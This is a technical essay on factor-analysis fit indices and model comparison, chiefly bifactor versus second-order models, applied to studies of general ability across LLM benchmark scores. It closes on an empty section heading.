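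Suppose a model implies that two benchmarks are uncorrelated, but their correlation in the data is 0.1. F is then −ln(1 − 0.1²), or about 0.01. The chi-square statistic is 1.0 with 100 LLMs, 5.9 with 591 and 40 with 4,000. The 5% limit for one degree of freedom is 3.84, so the analyst would keep the model with 100 LLMs and reject it with 591 or 4,000, although the misfit is the same. With 30 LLMs, even a correlation of 0.3 would give a chi-square below the limit.

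A simple model of benchmark scores is unlikely to be exactly true. *Evaluating Model Fit of Measurement Models in Confirmatory Factor Analysis* (Goretzko, Siemund and Sterner, 2023) points out that models hardly ever fit real data perfectly, so almost any model will be rejected if the sample is large enough. A significant chi-square test on scores from thousands of LLMs therefore shows that the model is wrong somewhere, but not that the error matters.

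### Four fit indices

Fit indices measure the size of the misfit. Of the four common ones, RMSEA and SRMR measure the distance from a perfect fit, while CFI and TLI measure the improvement over a baseline model in which all indicators are uncorrelated. In the table, χ²₀ and df₀ are the chi-square and degrees of freedom of that baseline.

| Index | Formula | What it measures | Customary cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
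| RMSEA (root mean square error of approximation) | √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))] | Misfit per degree of freedom, beyond what chance would produce | 0.06 or lower |
| SRMR (standardised root mean square residual) | √(mean squared gap between observed and implied correlations) | The typical error in a correlation | 0.08 or lower |
| CFI (comparative fit index) | 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀) | The share of the baseline's misfit that the model removes | 0.95 or higher |
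| TLI (Tucker–Lewis index) | 1 − (χ²/df − 1) / (χ²₀/df₀ − 1) | The same, but per degree of freedom | 0.95 or higher |

If χ² is smaller than df, programs set the RMSEA to 0 and the CFI to 1, but the TLI can rise above 1. An extra parameter uses up a degree of freedom, so it improves the RMSEA and the TLI only if it lowers χ² by more than the current ratio of χ² to df.

The cutoffs come from *Cutoff Criteria for Fit Indexes in Covariance Structure Analysis* (1999), in which Hu and Bentler combined the SRMR with one other index to judge fit.

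### Two LLM studies with opposite results

Ilić and Gignac's final model, a bifactor model of twelve test scores from 591 LLMs, has a χ² of 250.42 with 44 degrees of freedom. Its CFI of 0.984, TLI of 0.977 and SRMR of 0.025 are all well within the usual limits. Its RMSEA of 0.089 is above both Hu and Bentler's cutoff and the looser limit of 0.08 that Ilić and Gignac had set.

The RMSEA is the square root of (250.42 − 44) / (44 × 590), which is 0.089. If the LLMs are independent, its 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.10, so sampling error alone probably doesn't explain why it is above 0.06.

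The baseline chi-square can also be calculated from the CFI. A CFI of 0.984 means that the model's excess chi-square, 206.42, is 1.6% of the baseline's. The baseline's excess is therefore about 12,900, and adding its 66 degrees of freedom gives a χ²₀ near 13,000. Allowing for rounding in both the CFI and the TLI narrows this to about 13,300. The baseline fits this badly because the twelve tests correlate 0.73 on average, and some pairs correlate 0.99. Removing 98% of such a large misfit can still leave a lot of misfit. If weaker correlations had produced a baseline chi-square of 2,000 with everything else the same, the CFI would have been 0.893 and the RMSEA still 0.089.

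Strong correlations also explain how a tiny SRMR can accompany a large chi-square. Suppose a model understates the correlation between two tests by 0.02. This gap affects the SRMR equally whatever share of each test's variance is residual, but it adds more to the chi-square when that share is small. If half of the variance is residual, the gap amounts to a correlation of 0.04 between the residuals and adds about 1 to the chi-square with 591 LLMs. If only 5% is residual, it amounts to a residual correlation of 0.40 and adds about 100.

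Ilić and Gignac accepted their model because its SRMR was low, and cited simulations in which the RMSEA was overly sensitive to correlated residuals missing from a model. This defence is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce the correlations closely. But missing correlated residuals violate local independence, so if the defence applies here, some tests probably share something that the model omits.

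Related LLMs could also have raised the RMSEA. If the sample contained only 104 distinct LLMs, each counted 5.7 times, an exactly correct model would produce a chi-square of about 250 on average. Ilić and Gignac had removed many near-copies, so duplication probably explains only part of the excess.

Hardy and colleagues found the opposite pattern with samples of single items. Averaged over those samples, their bifactor model has an RMSEA of 0.049, which meets the usual cutoff, but a CFI of 0.843, a TLI of 0.829 and an SRMR of 0.113, which do not. The formulas show how the RMSEA and the TLI can diverge. If RMSEA₀ is the RMSEA of the baseline model, then

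TLI = 1 − (RMSEA/RMSEA₀)²

The CFI has the same form, except that it multiplies the squared ratio by df/df₀. Solving for RMSEA₀ gives about 0.58 for Ilić and Gignac's test totals and roughly 0.12 for Hardy and colleagues' items. The second figure is approximate because it comes from averages of adjusted indices.

The baseline model, which sets all correlations to zero, fits much better when the indicators are single items, because the large amount of noise in each answer weakens their correlations. Twelve indicators that all load 0.9 on one factor correlate 0.81 with one another, and the baseline's RMSEA is 0.49. If they all load 0.4, they correlate only 0.16, and the baseline's RMSEA is 0.12. A factor model then has little misfit to remove, so even a small amount left over is a large share of the baseline's misfit. In that case, a TLI of 0.95 requires an RMSEA of about 0.026.

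Weak correlations don't explain the high SRMR of 0.113, because the SRMR doesn't use the baseline model. Each fit used about 3,000 LLMs, so sampling error in the tetrachoric correlations would typically be around 0.03 to 0.05, and most of the SRMR must reflect real misfit. Hardy and colleagues' model does well only on the RMSEA, so their warning that trivially small residuals can raise the RMSEA in samples of this size doesn't explain its weaker results on the other indices.

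Ilić and Gignac's model has an excellent fit by the CFI and Hardy and colleagues' model fails, but the results are reversed by the RMSEA. A single index is therefore not enough to judge whether a model fits. Comparing the same index across studies is also misleading when one study uses total scores and the other uses individual items.

### Why fixed cutoffs are disputed

Hu and Bentler derived their cutoffs from simulations. They generated data from a known model with three factors and five indicators per factor, fitted both correct and incorrect models, and looked for index values that separated the two. The incorrect models left out either loadings on a second factor or correlations between factors. In *Why we need to abandon fixed cutoffs for goodness-of-fit indices*, Groskurth, Bluemke and Lechner (2023) object that results from such a narrow set of conditions don't carry over to other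 models, such as one-factor models, which can't contain either error.

Groskurth and colleagues fitted almost six million models to simulated data, varying the estimator, the size of the loadings, the sample size and other conditions. The fit indices usually became worse as the errors in the model became larger, but they also depended heavily on the other conditions. When a model was wrong, higher loadings usually worsened the RMSEA but sometimes improved the CFI. In one case, when two factors were correlated, leaving out more of the second-factor loadings made the fit look better even though this made the model's errors larger.

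The estimator affects how the two LLM studies compare. In Groskurth and colleagues' simulations, the indices other than the SRMR responded least to errors under diagonally weighted least squares. Hardy and colleagues obtained their RMSEA of 0.049 with that method, so it is weaker evidence of good fit than the same value from maximum likelihood would be.

The psychometricians Daniel McNeish and Melissa Wolf proposed dynamic cutoffs, which a computer derives separately for each study. Goretzko and colleagues describe the procedure:

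- The analyst supplies the model, its estimated loadings and the sample size.
- The program simulates many data sets from this model, fits the model to each one, and records the fit indices. This shows what to expect if the model is correct.
- It adds an extra path, such as a loading on a second factor, and simulates data from the altered model. It then fits the original model to these data, which shows what to expect if the model is wrong by that amount.
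- It looks for a cutoff that rejects the correct model at most 5% of the time and accepts the wrong one at most 5% of the time.

Sometimes no such cutoff exists, especially with small samples and unreliable indicators. The study then can't reliably detect an error of the chosen size, whatever its fit indices are.

The resulting limits can be stricter or looser than Hu and Bentler's. Goretzko and colleagues calculated them for 34 published psychological models and found stricter limits on average, at 0.973 for the CFI, 0.053 for the RMSEA and 0.050 for the SRMR. Only about one model in seven met its own CFI limit. The procedure gave looser limits of 0.929, 0.067 and 0.089 for a five-factor questionnaire in *Validation of the death reflection scale among older people*. A newer version of the method handles any structure, and *Item response theory modelling of the trait emotional intelligence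 questionnaire-short form* applies it to a bifactor model.

Dynamic cutoffs still depend on a judgement about how large an error must be to matter. They also become stricter as the sample grows, so a very large sample can again lead researchers to reject a model with negligible errors. For LLMs, the simulation that sets the cutoffs should generate families of related cases, because independent cases would make the expected chi-square of a correct model too low.

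### Comparing models

Analysts can choose between models without a cutoff for absolute fit. If one model is nested in another, they can use the likelihood-ratio test, which subtracts the larger model's chi-square from the smaller one's. If the extra restrictions in the smaller model are true, the difference follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of those restrictions. The difference doesn't follow this distribution when a restriction sets a parameter at the limit of its possible values, such as a factor correlation of 1.

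Two other measures, the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), also work for models that aren't nested, such as the correlated-factor and bifactor models:

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k
BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N

The AIC is 2k − 2 ln L and the BIC is k ln N − 2 ln L, where L is the likelihood at the best estimates, k is the number of free parameters, and N is the sample size. Lower values are better, but only differences between models fitted to the same data are meaningful. Each extra parameter has to reduce −2 ln L by more than 2 to improve the AIC, and by more than ln N to improve the BIC.

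In the twelve-test example, the bifactor model has eight more parameters than the second-order model. With 591 LLMs, the extra parameters must lower the chi-square by about 15.5 to be justified under the likelihood-ratio test at the 5% level, 16 under the AIC and 51 under the BIC, so the three criteria can disagree. In SAS's example with Thurstone's nine tests, the six proportionality constraints had a p-value of about 0.03, which corresponds to a chi-square difference of about 14. The likelihood-ratio test and the AIC, which requires a drop of 12, favour the bifactor model, but the BIC requires a drop of 32 and favours the second-order model.

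With very large samples, the criteria disagree less, but their answer is no more useful. If the simpler model's restrictions are even slightly false, the expected chi-square difference grows roughly in proportion to the number of LLMs, while the BIC's penalty grows only with its logarithm. All three criteria therefore eventually favour the larger model. Counting related LLMs as independent makes this happen sooner. In Hardy and colleagues' comparisons, the tests favoured the bifactor model over every simpler structure in all of their item samples. With thousands of LLMs, this shows that the simpler structures are not exactly right, but judging the size of the difference requires separate evidence.

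### Finding where a model fails

A poor fit index doesn't show which part of a model is wrong. The simplest way to find out is to subtract the correlations the model implies from the observed ones. A positive residual means that the model understates the correlation between two indicators, and a negative residual means that the model overstates it. For example, a group of positive residuals among benchmarks that share an answer format would suggest a missing method factor.

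Modification indices make the search more systematic. For each parameter the model fixes, usually at zero, the modification index estimates how much the chi-square would fall if the analyst freed it. The program calculates this from the slope and curvature of the likelihood at the current estimates, without refitting the model. If the restriction is true, the index follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, so values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

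The expected parameter change estimates the value a fixed parameter would take if it were freed. For a residual covariance, its standardised form is a correlation between two residuals. Analysts need it alongside the modification index, which depends on the sample size as well as the size of the error. A residual correlation of 0.05 among 4,000 LLMs and one of 0.30 among 110 LLMs both give a modification index of about 10, but only the second correlation is likely to matter.

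Neither number explains the error. Take the four benchmarks from the one-factor example with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and suppose that benchmarks 3 and 4 correlate 0.70 instead of the predicted 0.42. Three different changes make the model fit perfectly:

- The residuals of benchmarks 3 and 4 have a covariance of 0.28, perhaps because the two benchmarks share an answer format.
- The residuals of benchmarks 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.29, and the loadings become 0.70, 0.62, 0.90 and 0.77.
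- Benchmarks 1 and 2 measure one ability and benchmarks 3 and 4 another, and the two abilities correlate 0.77.

These models are equivalent. Each has one degree of freedom and requires the same equation between correlations, r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃. They would fit any data that satisfy this equation equally well, except where one of them needs an impossible value. In real data, the modification indices for the two residual covariances would be equal. No fit index can separate the models, and the AIC and BIC can't either, because the models have the same number of parameters. The second-order and correlated-factor models with three groups, described earlier, are also equivalent to each other.

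If benchmarks 3 and 4 correlate so strongly because both are multiple-choice, converting one to open-ended questions should lower their correlation towards 0.42. If the shared format belongs to benchmarks 1 and 2 instead, the conversion should make little difference.

Models that aren't equivalent can also be hard to tell apart. With six benchmarks, the second-order model has nine constraints that the correlated-factor model lacks, yet in Hardy and colleagues' data both have an RMSEA of 0.054 and their CFIs are 0.803 and 0.804.

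### Changing a model after seeing the data

Freeing the parameter with the largest modification index always improves the fit, and an analyst can repeat this until the fit indices meet their cutoffs. A good fit then no longer tests the theory, because the analyst has used the same data to revise the model. The analysis has become exploratory, even though it uses the same software and formulas as a confirmatory one.

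Part of the improvement will be due to chance. A one-factor model of twelve tests fixes 66 residual covariances at zero. Even if the model is exactly true, about three of them will have a significant modification index at the 5% level. With 60 items there are 1,770 residual covariances, and about 89 will be significant. The largest can look convincing, especially since it is usually easy to think of something two benchmarks have in common.

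Ilić and Gignac's planned second-order model failed, so they explored the data and then specified a bifactor model. They let the residuals of two pairs of tests correlate because those pairs had correlations of 0.95 and 0.97, and added a third pair after looking at the modification indices. The third addition makes sense, since both tests include questions from the same elementary mathematics set. But they made all these decisions using the same 591 LLMs from which they calculated the fit indices, so the CFI of 0.984 describes how well the revised model summarises those LLMs, rather than the result of a test it could easily have failed. The study's two larger samples don't provide an independent test either, because they came from the same pool.

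Hardy and colleagues averaged expected parameter changes over many random samples of items to reduce the role of chance. A residual relationship between two benchmarks that persists across these samples is unlikely to come from a few odd questions. However, the LLMs were largely the same each time, so a pattern peculiar to one popular model family could also persist.

A revised model can be tested again on a fresh sample. The analyst keeps the revised structure unchanged, including every correlated residual, and fits it to LLMs that played no part in the revision. Most features that arose by chance should then disappear, leaving the real ones. Goretzko and colleagues recommend this step after any search for modifications. The fresh sample needs new LLM families, not just new fine-tunes of the same base LLMs.

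With pre-registration, the researcher publishes the model, the fit criteria and any permitted changes before seeing the results, so readers can tell predictions from later adjustments. Pre-registration doesn't guarantee good criteria, however. *Validation of the Parent-report Pandemic Anxiety Scale (PAS-P)* followed a pre-registered plan that required a CFI of at least 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.08, but counted values within 0.20 of these thresholds as a partial success. Taken literally, that would include a CFI of 0.75 and an RMSEA of 0.27.

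Pre-registration is hard to make convincing for existing leaderboards, because the scores are already public and researchers may have looked at them. A plan would be much more persuasive if it named the benchmarks and committed to testing LLMs released after a certain date.

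## Why a bifactor model can fit best without being true

Bifactor models nearly always fit better than the alternatives when researchers compare them. Hardy and colleagues found this in all their samples of benchmark items, and the pattern is much the same in research on people. Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2019), in *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?*, reviewed 56 studies from 2010 to 2017 that compared correlated-factor and bifactor models of mental disorders. The researchers in 95% of those studies judged the bifactor model superior. This could be because a general factor acts directly on every score, or because the bifactor model is flexible enough to fit data that some other structure produced.

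### How stray correlations end up in group factors

In the twelve-test example, the bifactor model has eight more parameters than the second-order model, which lower the chi-square by 8 on average if the second-order model is exactly true. Where the parameters are added also matters, because the three group-factor loadings in each group can usually match whatever correlations among its tests the general factor leaves unexplained. Unless this requires impossible values, the bifactor model here is equivalent to a model with one general factor and a free residual correlation between each pair of tests in the same group.

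Suppose that general ability affects the tests only through the four group abilities, with the loadings from the second-order example. Suppose also that tests 2 and 3 share an answer format in each of the mathematics, knowledge and code groups, which gives their residuals a correlation of 0.2. The correlation between those two tests rises from 0.56 to 0.65 in each group, and nothing else changes. With 591 LLMs, the average chi-squares are roughly these:

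| Model | Degrees of freedom | Chi-square without strays | Chi-square with three strays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated factors | 48 | 48 | 78 |
| Second-order | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Bifactor | 42 | 42 | 42 |

The bifactor model reproduces the altered correlations exactly. Its general loadings stay the same, while its group loadings in mathematics change from 0.39, 0.35 and 0.31 to 0.29, 0.47 and 0.41. The other two models have only one loading per test to explain correlations both inside and outside the group, so they can't adjust in this way.

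The gap between the second-order and bifactor models is now 38 instead of 8. That is well above the thresholds for the likelihood-ratio test and the AIC, so both will usually favor the bifactor model. The BIC is stricter and will usually favor the second-order model, but with 1,000 LLMs it will favor the bifactor model more often than not. An analyst who accepts the bifactor model will wrongly conclude that general ability acts on the tests directly and that mathematics test 1 depends least on specifically mathematical skill. Yet the second-order model's RMSEA is only about 0.03, so its absolute fit gives no reason to reject it.

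A stray correlation between a mathematics test and a code test is harder for the bifactor model to fit. Raising both tests' loadings on the general factor can match it, but the model then predicts correlations with the remaining tests that are too high.

### Simulations with a known structure

Researchers can check this reasoning by simulating data from a known structure. Murray and Johnson (2013), in *The limitations of model fit in comparing the bi-factor versus higher-order models*, simulated three data sets of 500 people from a second-order structure based on 21 cognitive tests. The first data set followed the structure exactly, and the second-order and bifactor models had identical CFI, RMSEA and SRMR values. The second also contained six residual correlations of 0.1 and three cross-loadings of 0.2 (a cross-loading is a test's loading on a second group's factor). The third contained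 ten residual correlations and six cross-loadings, all between 0.1 and 0.2. The bifactor model fitted the second and third data sets better than the second-order model did. Murray and Johnson concluded that the bifactor model fits better "not necessarily because it is a better description of ability structure".

One data set per condition wasn't enough to tell how much of the result was due to chance. Morgan, Hodge and colleagues (2015), in *Are Fit Indices Biased in Favor of Bi-Factor Models*, drew 1,000 data sets per condition from each of three structures, without adding any strays. Half of their conditions had the same layout as the twelve-test example. The table shows how often each fitted model had the best value in samples of 800. The CFI rows add up to more than 100% when models tie.

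| True structure | Index | Bifactor | Correlated factors | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bifactor | CFI | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| Bifactor | BIC | 9% | 0% | 91% |
| Correlated factors | CFI | 4% | 99% | 5% |
| Correlated factors | BIC | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Second-order | CFI | 83% | 83% | 80% |
| Second-order | BIC | 0% | 0% | 100% |

When the second-order structure was true, the CFI usually produced a tie. It favoured a single model in only 195 of the 1,000 data sets. Of those 195, it favoured the bifactor model in 62% and the true model in 12%. The BIC erred towards the second-order model, favouring it every time it was true but also in 91% of the data sets that came from a bifactor structure.

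The bifactor model rarely fitted best when the data came from correlated factors, because the correlations among those factors were too uneven for a single general factor to reproduce, as in the product check. The paper's tables and abstract support this result, but one paragraph states the opposite, and Greene and colleagues repeat that statement.

Greene and colleagues then tested how omitting a single parameter affects the comparison between correlated-factor and bifactor models. They generated data from three correlated factors with eleven indicators, in samples of 500 to 40,000, and added either one cross-loading or one residual correlation of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. Neither fitted model included the added parameter. For continuous scores with a cross-loading, the average CFI, TLI, RMSEA and SRMR never favoured the correlated-factor model, even when the cross-loading was only 0.1. About two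 thirds of the comparisons favoured the bifactor model and the rest were ties. The BIC nearly always favoured the correct correlated-factor model, but it favoured the bifactor model when a cross-loading of 0.3 or 0.5 was combined with a very large sample.

This three-group design favours the bifactor model more than a four-group design would. With three groups, the correlated-factor model is a special case of the bifactor model, so uneven correlations between the factors can't count against the bifactor model.

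Martina Bader and Morten Moshagen objected that the indices had worked correctly, because both fitted models were wrong and the indices favored the one whose implied correlations were closer to the data. Greene, Eaton and colleagues (2022) replied in *Model Fit Is a Fallible Indicator of Model Quality*. They accept that calculation but reject the inference researchers draw from it, since a model can reproduce a set of correlations more closely without recovering the arrangement of abilities behind them. The simulations support both points, but the second matters more for a theory of LLM capabilities.

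### Fitting random data

Fitting propensity is a model's ability to fit many different patterns of data. One way to measure it is to fit the model to random data that contain no structure. *On the complexity of item response theory models* (Bonifay and Cai, 2017) compared five models on 1,000 such data sets. Each data set spread 10,000 simulated test-takers at random over the 128 possible answer patterns for seven right-or-wrong items, as described in Bonifay's 2016 slides, *Rethinking Complexity in Item Response Theory Models*. A bifactor model and an exploratory two-factor model, each with 20 free parameters, tended to fit regardless of the data. A one-factor model that allows for guessing fitted far less often, although it had 21 parameters. Two models that sort people by the skills they have mastered also had 20 parameters but fitted only particular kinds of data, so the number of parameters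 can't explain the difference.

How often a bifactor model fits random data depends on how its variables are grouped. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues, in *Reassessing the fitting propensity of factor models*, fitted models of 16 variables to 10,000 random correlation matrices and counted how often the discrepancy F fell below a loose limit. Bifactor models with three, four and five group factors, each with 48 parameters, met the limit for 41.7%, 35.0% and 29.6% of the matrices. With fewer group factors, the groups are larger and more pairs of variables share a group factor, which can absorb correlations that the general factor leaves unexplained. In these models, 35, 24 and 18 of the 120 pairs shared a group factor.

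In another comparison, however, a model with five correlated factors and a restricted bifactor model with the same number of parameters passed about equally often, but on partly different matrices. It would therefore be informative if only one of them fit.

Bader and Moshagen (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Assessing the fitting propensity of factor models*. They fitted common factor models to three million random matrices and found that the number of parameters largely explained the differences in fit. They concluded that the RMSEA and TLI therefore allow a fair comparison. Bonifay and colleagues object that Bader and Moshagen never compared models with equal numbers of parameters, considered only positive correlations, and, in one of their studies, discarded between 33% and 78% of the matrices because at least one model failed to converge. The restriction to positive correlations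 matters less for benchmark scores, which are almost always positively correlated. Discarding matrices is a more serious problem because convergence failures occur mostly in bifactor models. In Greene and colleagues' simulations, 7.8% of bifactor fits failed, compared with 0.008% of correlated-factor fits.

Real data also contain noise that isn't spread evenly. Steven Reise and colleagues examined a self-esteem questionnaire in 2016 and warned that a bifactor model may fit better because it accommodates "implausible, possibly invalid, response patterns". The LLM equivalent would be a formatting failure. If 3% of LLMs can't produce the answer format that mathematics tests 2 and 3 require, and score two standard deviations lower on both as a result, this adds 0.12 to the covariance between the two tests. That is more than the 0.09 that each stray added in the worked example. In a sample of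 thousands of LLMs, a few dozen misconfigured ones could therefore strengthen the case for a bifactor model.

### Group factors that vanish

A well-fitting bifactor model can still have loadings that make no sense. Michael Eid and colleagues noted in 2017 that in many applications at least one group factor lacks a loading it should have. In other cases a whole group factor disappears because the general factor captures its content. Greene and colleagues describe a 2014 study that proposed a general factor of mental disorder, the "p factor". Its group factor for thought disorder collapsed, so the general factor represented thought disorder instead. The researchers then interpreted the general factor as disordered thought, which Greene and colleagues call largely tautological.

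The same could happen with LLMs. If the mathematics group factor vanished, the "general" factor would be mathematical ability, and the code factor would be whatever coding skill mathematics doesn't predict. Eid and colleagues suggest doing this deliberately by choosing one group as the reference, omitting its group factor, and allowing the other group factors to correlate. The general factor then has a definite meaning, but it is no longer evidence for a general ability.

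### The case for the bifactor model

Gignac argued in 2016 that the bifactor model tends to fit better than the second-order model because the second-order model's proportionality constraint is often false. In Gignac's simulations, the bifactor model's advantage grew with the size of the violation, and the unmodeled complexity that Murray and Johnson had added to their simulated data also violated the constraint. Molenaar (2016), in *On the Distortion of Model Fit in Comparing the Bifactor Model*, replied that this pattern should be expected in model comparisons generally.

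Gignac's explanation is correct for the worked example. The strays change the ratio of general to group loadings for the three mathematics tests from 2.1 each to 2.8, 1.5 and 1.5, so proportionality fails. But this failure shows only that the simple second-order model is wrong. The failure is caused by a shared answer format, not a direct effect of general ability.

The most extensive evidence for the bifactor model comes from *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (Cucina and Byle, 2017), which used 58 data sets from 31 human test batteries, with 1.7 million test-takers. In 166 comparisons, the bifactor model had the higher CFI 165 times, the higher TLI 156 times and the lower RMSEA 156 times. Its median CFI was 0.922, compared with 0.846 for the second-order model.

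Cucina and Byle argue that bias alone wouldn't produce a result as consistent as 165 out of 166 comparisons, which exceeds the rates at which Morgan and colleagues found the bifactor model among the best when a second-order structure was true. But Morgan and colleagues' data contained no strays, and real test batteries probably contain many. With strays and large samples, a second-order structure would also produce near-unanimous results. The 166 comparisons also overlap, because some of them analyse the same data in several ways. And the bifactor model's median RMSEA of 0.085 suggests that it usually isn't the true structure either.

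A further analysis by Cucina and Byle is harder to dismiss. They split three large data sets into random halves, used one half to find residual correlations and other paths missing from the models, and checked the fit in the other half. In an American vocational test battery from 1979, the largest missing path was between paragraph comprehension and word knowledge. Adding it raised the second-order model's CFI from 0.904 to 0.922 and the bifactor model's from 0.961 to 0.980. The bifactor model still fit better in all three data sets with every worthwhile path added. The largest missing paths therefore don't account for its advantage, though many small ones still might.

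The bifactor and second-order models may also both be wrong to assume that abilities have a common cause. In *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,000 data sets from each of three structures based on the WAIS-IV, a widely used adult intelligence test with 15 subtests. The structures were a bifactor model, a second-order model and a network, in which abilities are linked directly and have no common cause. They found no bias in the fit measures, but warned that researchers draw biased conclusions when they use indices of absolute fit to rank models. The network simulations reproduced the pattern that published studies report, including the bifactor model's advantage over the second-order model, but the simulations from a true bifactor structure did not.

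### Checks that separate structure from flexibility

A simple check is to assign the tests to groups at random, refit the bifactor model, and repeat this many times. Twelve tests can form four groups of three in 15,400 ways. If the intended grouping fits hardly better than a random one, the group factors are only absorbing leftover correlations. If it fits clearly better, the groups are real, but the second-order and correlated-factor models use the same groups, so the check can't show which of the three models is right.

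Parameters that have fitted noise make a model worse at predicting held-out responses. To test for this, the analyst hides some of an LLM's answers, estimates its factor values from the rest, and predicts the hidden ones. The loadings used should come from other LLM families. A bifactor model that owes its fit to chance will predict worse than a simpler model, but one that has captured a shared answer format will predict better, because the format affects the hidden answers too. Better prediction therefore shows that the extra loadings capture something repeatable, which may or may not be an ability.

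Simulating from each rival shows how large an advantage to expect if that rival is true. The analyst generates data from the fitted second-order model, fits both models to the data, and records the difference in chi-square, then repeats this with data from the fitted bifactor model. In the twelve-test example, an exact second-order structure gives a difference of 8 on average and seldom more than 16, but the same structure with three strays gives 38 on average. A difference of 38 is therefore evidence against the exact structure, but not against one with a few strays. The simulations need to include slightly imperfect versions of each rival, as well as families of related LLMs.

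Trying new indicators checks the bifactor model more strictly than trying new LLMs, because a stray correlation belongs to particular tests. If tests 2 and 3 share a format, the bifactor model's advantage should shrink when other mathematics tests replace them. If the general factor is a real ability, it should survive the replacement. Greene and colleagues describe a study of mental disorders that dropped one of 15 indicators at a time from the general factor. Correlations between the resulting general factors ranged from −0.9 to 0.9, so what the study called the general factor depended heavily on single indicators.

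The loadings need inspection too. Group loadings near zero, negative loadings, large standard errors, or a group factor that rests on one test suggest that the factor isn't measuring the ability it is named after. Ordinary-looking loadings are weaker evidence that it is. In the worked example, the mathematics group loadings of 0.29, 0.47 and 0.41 look ordinary, but a shared answer format has distorted all three.

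## Confirmatory models of benchmark totals

Ilić and Gignac applied the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities to LLMs. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, about 16 broad abilities below it, and many narrow skills below those. They chose four of the broad abilities and assigned three tests to each.

| Ability | What it covers | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | HellaSwag, GSM8K, elementary mathematics questions from MMLU |
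| Quantitative knowledge | Mathematical facts and procedures | Three more sets of MMLU mathematics questions |
| Reading and writing | Understanding written text | WinoGrande, MMLU questions on European history and on US history |
| Domain-specific knowledge | Specialised subjects | Three sets of MMLU questions, on law and ethics, health, and mixed subjects |

Nine of the twelve tests are parts of MMLU, so most of them share a source and a multiple-choice format.

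### Why the planned model failed

The planned second-order model gave two of the four group factors significantly negative residual variances. The published correlations, averaged in the table below, suggest why. Each diagonal entry is the average correlation among the three tests of one ability, and each of the other entries is the average correlation between tests of two different abilities.

| | Fluid reasoning | Quantitative | Reading | Knowledge |
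|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Quantitative | | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Reading | | | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Knowledge | | | | 0.98 |

Tests of one ability should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other abilities. The fluid reasoning tests do the opposite. HellaSwag, for example, correlates 0.95 with WinoGrande, a reading test, but only 0.45 with the elementary mathematics test in its own group. Campbell and Fiske criticised an old test of social intelligence for the same problem.

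A rough estimate of the correlation between two group factors is the average correlation between the groups divided by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. For fluid reasoning and domain knowledge, this gives 0.74/√(0.55 × 0.98), or 1.01. In a second-order model, a correlation above 1 between two group factors requires at least one of them to load above 1 on the general factor, which makes that factor's residual variance negative.

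The assignment of mathematics questions to tests also contributed to the failure. Elementary mathematics questions from MMLU supplied one of the fluid reasoning tests and parts of two quantitative tests. Yet that fluid reasoning test correlates only 0.35 with the quantitative test that consists entirely of such questions, the lowest of all 66 correlations. Ilić and Gignac concede that their measures of fluid reasoning were acceptable at best, because two of the three involved mathematics and none used the abstract figure puzzles common in human testing. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether LLMs have a separate fluid reasoning ability, but it does show that these twelve tests don't group according to their labels.

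### The model they found instead

Ilić and Gignac then explored the data with parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the corresponding factor in random data of the same size. The analysis indicated one factor, but a one-factor model had a TLI of only 0.814. Adding a second factor raised the TLI to 0.870, still below their minimum of 0.95, and produced the unstable HellaSwag loading mentioned earlier.

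The final model is a bifactor model with a general factor, one group factor for reading and knowledge, and three correlated residuals. It fits acceptably on every index except the RMSEA. Loadings on the general factor range from 0.64 to 0.96 and average 0.81, and those on the group factor average 0.50. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance of the twelve scores, compared with 40–50% in typical human studies.

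Ilić and Gignac also report an omega hierarchical of 0.94, but their other figures imply a lower value. The squared general loadings sum to 7.87, so the loadings sum to at most √(12 × 7.87) = 9.72. The general factor then contributes at most 9.72² = 94.4 to the variance of the total of the standardised scores. That variance is 108.1 according to the correlation matrix, so the general factor's share is at most 0.87. Ilić and Gignac put the usual human values in the middle to high 0.80s, so this measure gives no reason to think the general factor is stronger in LLMs.

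They had predicted positive correlations and a general factor. The correlations were clearly positive, but the general factor they report and the merged reading and knowledge factor both come from the revised model. The merger isn't surprising, because reading and domain knowledge correlated at 0.91 in a study they cite of 6,701 schoolchildren.

### General ability or mathematics?

The general factor may also be narrower than its name suggests, because the five tests that seem to load only on it are all mathematical. The final model has 44 degrees of freedom and therefore 34 free parameters. Twelve general loadings, twelve residual variances and three residual covariances make 27, which leaves seven group loadings. Six belong to the reading and knowledge tests, and the seventh probably belongs to HellaSwag, which correlates 0.79 to 0.95 with those six.

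Mathematics thus has no group factor of its own, so the general factor has to account for everything the mathematics tests share, apart from one correlated residual. The previous section described this situation, in which a "general" factor takes over the content of a missing group factor. A set of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions has the highest general loading, 0.96. Ilić and Gignac suggest that LLMs good at mathematics have the precision and error correction that other tasks also need, but a factor that was simply mathematical ability would produce the same high loading.

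Two correlated abilities with no general ability would produce almost the same loadings. The rough method used above gives a correlation of 0.84 between a mathematics factor behind the five tests and a language and knowledge factor behind the other seven. Relabelling the mathematics factor as the general factor gives an average loading of about 0.80 on it for the twelve tests, and about 0.51 for the seven language tests on what is left of the second factor. The published averages are 0.81 and 0.50. Kearns describes the result as a two-factor model, which is safer than calling it a general ability plus a specific one.

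### One factor for six benchmarks

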